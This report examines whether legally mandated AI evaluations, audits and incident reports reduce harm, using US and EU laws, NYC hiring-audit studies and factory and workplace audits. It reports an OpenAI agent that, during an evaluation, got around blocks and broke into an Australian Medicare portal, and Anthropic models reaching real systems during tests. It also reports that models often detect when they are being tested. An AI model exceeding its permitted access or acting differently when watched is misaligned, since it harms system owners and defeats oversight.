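# Must a mandated AI evaluation, audit or report be proved to work? Evidence, incremental regulation and deference

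## What the laws require and what "working" would mean

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. An audit is a check, by someone independent of the developer, on whether a system or company meets a stated criterion. For years companies decided for themselves whether to do either and what to tell the public. Since 2021, New York City, several US states and the European Union have legally required at least some companies to carry out testing, auditing, disclosure or reporting. Such a requirement is a mandate, and its efficacy is how far it achieves its stated goal.

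Legislators, companies and researchers disagree about how well these mandates work, and about whether a state should have to show that a mandate works at all before imposing it.

### The duties

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first of the laws on the most powerful AI models, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The enacted text, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that documents their procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a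 model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only three routes count: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; and escape from the control of the developer or user.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

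| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Who receives the result | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Public; Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Anyone who builds or substantially modifies generative AI for public use in California | Post a summary of the training data on twelve points | Public | 1 January 2026 |
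| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53, for models with a New York link | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours | Public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus a yearly independent audit | Public; state emergency agency; Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
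| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion | Obtain a bias audit every year; publish a summary; notify candidates | Public; candidates | 1 January 2023; enforcement from 5 July 2023 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | All: keep technical documentation, publish a training-data summary. Systemic risk: evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report serious incidents | EU AI Office; companies that build on the model; public | 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 |

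Among the laws on frontier models, only the EU Act directly orders a developer to evaluate its model. The three states require the developer to describe how it assesses risk and then do what it described. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in its September 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and obliges developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

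Illinois went further than the other two. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), another law-firm briefing, calls it the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. The required audit is narrower than that description suggests. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with section 10, which covers frameworks, model reports and truthful statements. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, the fee may not depend on the outcome, and the developer must give the auditor access to its unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

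Nothing on that list requires an opinion on whether the model is safe. Because section 10 obliges the developer to follow its own framework, a competent auditor will check whether the promised tests took place, but the developer decided which tests to promise. State officials get a copy redacted by the developer, and DLA Piper notes that the Act gives them no explicit right to the unredacted version.

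### From a test to less harm

Companies can obey every one of these laws without making anybody safer. For a testing or reporting duty to reduce harm, six things have to hold:

1. The risk is real.
2. The evaluation measures it.
3. The developer reports the result truthfully.
4. Someone able to act receives the result.
5. That person acts.
6. Harm falls.

Even if each of the six links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the whole chain has only about a 26% chance of holding (0.8 to the sixth power). The 80% is only an illustration; nobody has measured these odds.

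A test for bioweapons capability illustrates the chain. Suppose a developer under SB 53 asks its new model several hundred questions about laboratory work with viruses, such as why a culture failed or which step to repeat. Its framework sets the danger threshold at the average score of trained virologists, and the model scores above it.

Whether the risk is real depends on facts outside the test, chiefly whether there are people who want such a weapon and lack mainly the know-how. The test may also overstate the risk, because growing a pathogen takes practical skill, materials and time, and a model could answer written questions very well yet be of little use to a novice in the lab. If the testers fail to draw out an ability that a determined user would find, the test will understate the risk.

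SB 53 is strongest on truthful reporting. The developer must publish a summary of the assessment and its results by the day it deploys the model. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, although the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law also protects safety employees who report violations. If the test is sound and shows that the model crossed the threshold, a developer that complies will therefore report that result.

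Less information reaches the state and the public. The developer may redact whatever it must to protect public safety, which would probably include the details of a bioweapons test. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. For publicly released models, its staff would read the same information on the developer's website as the public.

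The chain can break at this point because SB 53 gives no official the power to block the release. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, the developer is constrained by its own framework. If it promised extra safeguards at the threshold and does not add them, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. It may also rewrite the framework, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The mandate can therefore succeed fully at the reporting stage without changing who can use the model.

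Suppose instead that the developer installs a filter that refuses dangerous questions. The filter still reduces harm only if an attacker cannot get the same help elsewhere, for instance from a company below the thresholds. California's legislators recognized this gap, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

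Defenders of disclosure laws can fairly point out that a developer may fix a problem to avoid publishing a bad result, in which case no outside reader has to act. The same requirement could also lead a less scrupulous company to test less, or to set a threshold that its model will not reach.

New York City's hiring law requires employers to obtain an audit but not to act on its result. Local Law 144, whose text is in AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), bars employers from using an automated screening tool without a recent bias audit. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by that of the most-favoured group to get an impact ratio. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in its guidance for employers, *Automated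 Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no specific action in response to a poor result. Federal, state and city bans on discrimination still apply. An employer can therefore keep using a tool after an accurate audit finds a poor result, unless someone brings a discrimination claim. The state comptroller called enforcement of the audit duty "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

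### Informing people and reducing harm

Some mandates aim only to inform, and these work once accurate, usable information reaches the people it is meant for.

California's AB 2013, the training-data law, is the clearest example. Its purpose is to let consumers compare competing systems and judge how much confidence to place in them, according to the Assembly's floor analysis, as summarised in Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). The twelve items that developers must disclose, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), fit that purpose. They include where the data came from, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. Anyone who doubted that the law works could test it within months by showing the disclosures to a few hundred customers, withholding them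 from a few hundred others, and seeing whether the first group understood the products better or chose differently.

Proving that a law reduces catastrophic harm is a separate task, and for rare events it may be impossible. Suppose catastrophes strike at random at a steady yearly rate r. The chance of seeing none in N years is e^(−rN), which drops to 5% when r is about 3/N. Thirty years without a catastrophe would therefore rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, only rates above about one per decade. It could not show that a law had cut the rate from one in fifty years to one in a hundred. Evidence can be gathered on the earlier links, which are whether the test predicts real ability, whether developers report honestly, and whether they add safeguards after a bad result. In practice, that evidence would have to stand in for proof that the law reduces catastrophic harm.

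A law's goal therefore matters a good deal to whoever must defend it, and SB 53's goal is ambiguous. Its findings state that "It is the intent of the Legislature to create more transparency", but that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same sentence in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). If the goal is transparency, SB 53 works if the public and the state learn what developers are doing. But another finding says the Act "aims to address" catastrophic risk, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described transparency as "the means of ensuring safety and accountability". If the goal is safety, the law has to deliver all six links.

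The modest goal of informing the public also has a legal weakness. In the United States, a duty to publish is compelled speech, and courts have generally held that consumers' curiosity alone does not justify it. A state that defends its law only as a way to inform people may therefore have to explain how the information is useful, and that explanation would again involve reducing harm.

### Who decides, and on what proof

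Two terms from the law of evidence are central to these disputes. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how strong that side's evidence must be. In an ordinary civil case the standard is "more likely than not". Some questions require "clear and convincing" evidence, and criminal guilt requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

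The burden of proof matters more as the standard of proof gets stricter. Suppose a judge thinks it 40% likely that an audit duty reduces harm, and the applicable standard amounts to 75% certainty (courts do not really attach numbers). If the state must prove that the duty works, 40% is far too low and the law is struck down. If the challenger must prove that it does not work, 60% is also too low, and the law is upheld on the same evidence. At a 75% standard, whoever carries the burden loses whenever the judge puts the probability that the duty works between 25% and 75%. A stricter standard widens that range. Under "more likely than not", the burden decides the outcome only when the judge finds the two possibilities about equally likely.

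Three kinds of decision-maker apply these ideas, and the first, a legislature, hardly does so formally. It needs votes to pass a bill and carries no burden of proof, though its members can demand evidence and a governor can veto a bill for lack of it. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on that ground. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) quotes his objection that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Newsom then convened an expert working group, and SB 53 grew out of its report.

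Legislatures are free to weigh the same uncertainty differently, as their choices on audits show. The July 2025 version of SB 53 required yearly third-party audits from 2030, a delay that would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. By September, lawmakers had dropped the audits to meet opponents' concerns. New York's final law also left them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In Illinois, a trade association, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, objected that the state had no infrastructure, standards or qualified evaluators for such audits. It urged legislators to study feasibility first, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that "a developing robust ecosystem" of auditors existed. The law firm Akerman, which recounts the exchange,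 considered the industry's concern substantial. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5.

The legislative record is the hearings, reports and findings a legislature had before it when it passed a law. For SB 53, this includes the committee analyses, testimony, the working group's report and sixteen findings in the Act. In the findings, the legislature describes the possibility of catastrophic risk and the unevenness of voluntary reporting by developers, and asserts that mandatory reporting "is required" to inform the government and the public. None of the findings includes a measured effect of disclosure on harm. How much that omission matters depends on who later reviews the law and how demanding the review is.

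An agency works within the power a statute gives it and usually has to give reasons. New York's new office may add reporting or publication duties to the RAISE Act to the extent that it "determines that doing so will facilitate safety and transparency". A company that disliked a new duty could challenge that determination. The legislature did not have to make such a finding before it voted.

When someone sues over a law, US judges assign the burden and standard of proof according to a level of scrutiny, which ranges from very lenient to very demanding. The first test of an AI disclosure law shows how much that assignment can matter. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court in California to block AB 2013 while its lawsuit ran, partly on the ground that the disclosures might be of no value to consumers. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. According to excerpts from the ruling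 in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, neither side's evidence convinced him. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the disclosures, but he accepted that litigation might show their usefulness to be limited. To get its order, xAI had to show that it would probably win, and with so little evidence it could show only that it might.

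At trial, the burden would shift to California. Under the test Judge Bernal thought applicable, the state would have to establish that the law directly advances a substantial interest, so a record just as thin would count against the state. xAI appealed, and the case was still pending in June 2026, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026).

AB 2013 is the easy case because it aims only to inform, and a judge could assess its usefulness partly by common sense. For frameworks, capability tests and audits meant to prevent catastrophe, for years the evidence will probably neither prove nor disprove that they work. A legislature, an agency or a court will have to decide anyway, which raises the question of who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

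## What is known about whether AI evaluations, audits and reports work

By December 2026, researchers had solid evidence on only a few of the steps by which a mandate might reduce harm. They knew something about whether tests measure the intended dangers, a good deal about whether New York City employers publish bias audits, and very little about what anyone does with the results.

### Biology tests and a real laboratory

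Most evaluations of AI models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark costs little, runs quickly and gives a score that developers can compare across models. By 2025 the leading large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were beating human experts on written questions about planning and troubleshooting biology experiments. These scores looked alarming because, if they carried over to the laboratory, a beginner with a chatbot might manage work that normally takes years of training.

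Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that screen out dangerous questions. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked.

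Over eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

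| Outcome | Internet plus AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks: forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed all three core tasks: actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The trial had only nine successes in all, too few to show whether the models help. The results for the core tasks are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. If AI had truly doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected it only about 36% of the time. So the trial does not show that the models were useless to a beginner.

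Finer measures suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

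The clearer finding is that the AI group succeeded only about a fifth as often as experts and forecasters had expected. This is partly because experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents, and participants who relied on them asked for materials sooner but chose the right ones no more often. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because much of the work is manual and easier to learn by watching.

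For a law such as SB 53, these results bear on whether the evaluation measures the risk. Models from mid-2025 would have come close to or passed a danger threshold set at trained virologists' average score, but beginners who used them in a laboratory mostly failed. Someone who wants a wide safety margin can accept a threshold that is crossed too early, but a developer that has to hold back a useful model, or a court that asks what crossing it proves, may not.

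The trial could also understate how much AI could help an attacker. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because more skilled users or better tools might get more out of the same models. They also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The models are also now old. The companies released GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 while the trial was still running. The results came out in February 2026, almost six months after the participants left the laboratory, and much stronger models have followed.

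No company will run an eight-week laboratory trial before every release, so mandated evaluations will mostly be quick written or automated tests. Occasional trials with people could still be used to check how far to trust those tests, provided that the trials enrol enough participants and set tasks that some of them can finish.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models now often suspect they are being tested. This is a particular weakness for tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do, because it makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior in use.

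Testing can also cause harm. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected what was meant to be a simulation to the internet. This bears on the last link, whether harm falls, because a law that leads companies to run dangerous tests more often creates more chances for such accidents. An estimate of the law's benefit would have to subtract the harm they cause.

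### New York's hiring audits

Outsiders can study New York City's Local Law 144 better than any other AI audit mandate because employers must post their audit summaries publicly. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023 they searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about an automated hiring tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

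The study cannot show how many of the 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives that score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer with no posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or might be breaking them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which researchers can count only the employers that comply.

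Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said that, to comply, it had stopped using the tools for New York jobs. This changed how the company hired, but nobody can say whether it made hiring fairer, because the law does not require an audit of the people who took over the screening.

Wright and colleagues' sample leans towards professional jobs because they drew it mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and it dates from the law's first months. A later, much longer search found more audits, but the overall result was similar. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours between July 2023 and late 2024 collecting every audit they could find. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by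 revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although much of that software may fall outside the law.

Employers may also be hiding bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators generally begin to suspect discrimination. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have an incentive to withhold a ratio of 0.6, for example, because publishing it would give a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination case. Such a case can cost far more than the city's maximum fine for one continuing violation, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500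 a year.

The city did little to change that calculation. The state comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency in charge. One test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits and carried out about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.)

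The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the auditor's independence, the data, the method or the public posting. All 32 came from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so the department's review could not have caught a company that had posted nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because it lacked resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violators that nobody has complained about.

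Weak enforcement and the small number of published audits could be enough to explain why the law has disappointed. If so, its results would not be evidence against auditing itself, since hardly anyone has tried it. But the audits that employers did publish also have serious faults, most of which stricter enforcement would not fix.

Missing data is the most common problem. Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined lacked this information for some of the people assessed. The missing data can change the impact ratio substantially. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's pass rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If it passed all 50 women instead,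 the ratio would rise to 1.2.

Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the calculation rests on an extreme assumption, because the missing applicants will rarely all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure dropped to 28%.

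Employers may also base an audit on data from other companies that use the same tool, and on many different jobs at once. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for appearing to merge all these data into one calculation. Merging can hide unequal pass rates. For example, if a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for another, each job has an impact ratio of 0.6. In the merged data, the tool passes 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the published ratio is a perfect 1.0.

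Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" where an employer has too little historical data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one case the auditor produced the scores with a random-number function, which gives every group about equal scores whatever the real tool does.

Despite these weaknesses, 53% of the 116 audits showed at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the far more favorable count by Wright and colleagues, because a single audit may report dozens of ratios and is included in the 53% if only one of them is low. Some audits therefore did detect possible discrimination, and some employers published it. Neither paper could track what happened next, such as whether an employer dropped the tool or a job seeker applied elsewhere.

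The law has so far failed mostly at two links in the chain, measurement and the publication of truthful results. Better enforcement could help with publication. The department now has a more aggressive commissioner, and *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450 and to create a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. If the city starts to fine employers and the number of posted audits jumps, that will be good evidence that weak enforcement was keeping the number low. The new audits would still pool jobs and leave out applicants of unknown race or sex, because the rules allow both. Local Law 144 has not tested whether a complete audit of a single employer's own decisions reduces bias.

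### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

Developers covered by SB 53 have had to report critical safety incidents to California since January 2026, but the state has not yet had to tell the public anything about them. Its first summary is due in 2027, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that it will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The Attorney General must also begin a yearly report on whistleblowers' disclosures, according to ZwillGen, another law firm.

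If those summaries show five incidents reported to the Office of Emergency Services in one year and fifteen in the next, the models may have become more dangerous or the companies may have reported more honestly, and readers cannot tell which from a total without names or details. A count of zero would be just as hard to interpret. Checking the companies' reports would require a second source, such as incidents revealed by victims or journalists.

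Proving a breach is also difficult for anyone outside the state government. Only the Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own safety framework, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A watchdog group that believes a developer skipped a promised test can say so publicly but must wait for the Attorney General to act. The Act gives employees some help. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for concerns, and a whistleblower who wins in court can recover attorneys' fees, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

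AB 2013, the training-data law, gives researchers even less information. Developers post their summaries on their own websites and send nothing to the state, so someone would have to visit the sites one by one, as the Cornell students did. There is also no list of the companies the law covers, so researchers can't tell how many summaries are missing. SB 53 mostly avoids that problem because very few companies meet its thresholds for computing power and revenue.

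An incident outside the United States gives a rough idea of what a reporting duty would change. In June 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked one of its agents (a model that can take actions by itself, such as browsing websites) to research public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages presented to the Australian parliament. After failing to get non-public data from one government health institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page, read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

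The breach took place on 18 June, US time. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while searching its records for misbehaving models, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The company emailed the Australian agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said publicly that he was deeply disappointed, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI attributed the time between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

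If a rule like California's had covered the incident, Australia could have heard 15 days sooner, because SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery and the deadline would have been 26 August. If the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois had applied from the same day, the deadline would have been 14 August, almost four weeks before the email. The longer part of the delay was the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, and only better monitoring, by the company or by the Australian government, would have shortened that part.

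If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company may even benefit from not looking. OpenAI found this breach because it chose to search what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs. A competitor that never ran such a search would have had nothing to report and missed no deadline. A reporting duty therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor.

California's rule probably would not have applied anyway. ZwillGen summarises a critical safety incident as model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control over the system. But the Act as passed in 2025 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt when the agent worked around repeated blocks and read part of a government server. The law was written for catastrophes, which are far more serious than this incident.

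Even when an incident is reportable, SB 53 requires the developer to tell only the state, not the owner of the system that its model broke into. For Australia, a warning sent straight to the portal's operator mattered much more than a report to California.

A report can be delayed after it arrives, as happened in Australia. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security tips that staff checked once a day, and nobody noticed the email until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, five days after the email, and told the national cybersecurity authorities that day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Even if OpenAI had written sooner, some of that delay would have remained unless the law also named an official contact with someone on duty.

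Once the right people knew about the flaw, the agency set about fixing it, and the government created a taskforce, ordered a review and began to examine whether OpenAI had committed an offence. According to TechRadar, three other Australian agencies may also have been affected, and their staff could begin to check only after the warning came. This is one case, and the prime minister was angry about it, so it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a routine filing. But it does suggest that faster notice has a concrete benefit, because the flaw stayed open all summer to anyone else who found it, and an earlier email would probably have shortened that exposure by two to four weeks.

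OpenAI also had a voluntary system, which did not inform the public of the breach. On 16 September, six days after it emailed Australia, the company published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, together with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare case. Under the framework, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A company has a fair reason to keep quiet until the victim has fixed the security hole. But a company that writes its own rules also decides how long to keep quiet, and a statutory deadline would at least take that decision away from it.

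### The missing measurement of harm

An effect on harm should be easiest to find under New York's hiring law, because employers make thousands of hiring decisions and discrimination shows up in ordinary statistics. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers still cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or merely made it harder to monitor. Gerchick and colleagues could match a 2023 report with a 2024 one in only 13 cases. Most of these reports gave no version number for the tool, so a better ratio in the second year might reflect a fairer tool, a different tool or a different set of applicants.

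A proper measurement would compare hiring before and after July 2023, at employers in the city and at similar employers elsewhere. The law doesn't require anyone to collect figures from before that date or from outside the city. The laws on frontier models are newer, and the disasters they target are too rare for a simple before-and-after count. As of December 2026, no study has shown that any AI evaluation, audit or reporting mandate has reduced the harm it was meant to prevent, or that such a mandate cannot do so.

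## What audit and disclosure mandates have achieved in other fields

Economists have measured whether mandated factory audits, workplace inspections, and disclosures by restaurants and power plants reduce harm. Their results conflict, sometimes over the same program. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the programs worked and what the researchers compared them with.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

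Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An outside auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to both the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a complete audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, which suggests that many auditors skipped at least some of the measurements.

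In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen by lottery. For two years they assigned these plants auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

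Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to file such a reading. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not from better auditors.

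The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower than at the other plants. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

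Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, but they had no comparison group that received every change except that one.

The Gujarat experiment is the best available evidence on how to design an AI audit. Illinois's rules on auditor independence still let the developer choose and pay the auditor, who will probably want to be hired again the next year. Gujarat's old system had the same weakness, and its formal safeguards did not fix it. Illinois auditors may behave better, since a false report on a famous AI company would attract far more attention than one on a textile mill, but nobody has tested whether that is enough.

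A state could also copy the repeat visits by paying a second team to rerun a random fifth of the tests a developer reports. Rerunning a test may well cost less than revisiting a factory, if the developer keeps the same version of the model available. Interpreting the result would be harder. In Gujarat the legal limit for one common measure of organic waste in water was 30 milligrams per litre, and the plants that discharged water without further treatment averaged 191. Under SB 53 each developer writes its own limits, so a second team could confirm a score without learning whether it indicated danger.

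New York City's hiring law is a closer match because it covers many employers and uses a defined ratio. But even under Gujarat's old system, the auditor's report went to the regulator whether or not the plant's owner wanted it to. In New York, a client can pay for an audit and keep the results private.

### Workplace inspections

An inspection removes the auditor's conflict of interest, because the state sends and pays the inspector. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected firms. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections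 reduced sales, employment or a firm's chance of survival.

The paper used injury figures from insurance claims because employers' own logs can be misleading. Inspectors often order a company to keep fuller records, so its recorded injuries may rise after a visit even if the workplace gets safer. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress with the same title as the paper, gave an example from the late 1980s. After the federal safety agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Counts of AI incidents will have the same flaw, since a fine for hiding one would probably raise the next year's count.

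The California study was only partly randomized. The agency chose which firms to inspect by lottery, but the researchers never saw the list it drew from, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. A Department of Labor review rated the study's evidence "moderate" for that reason.

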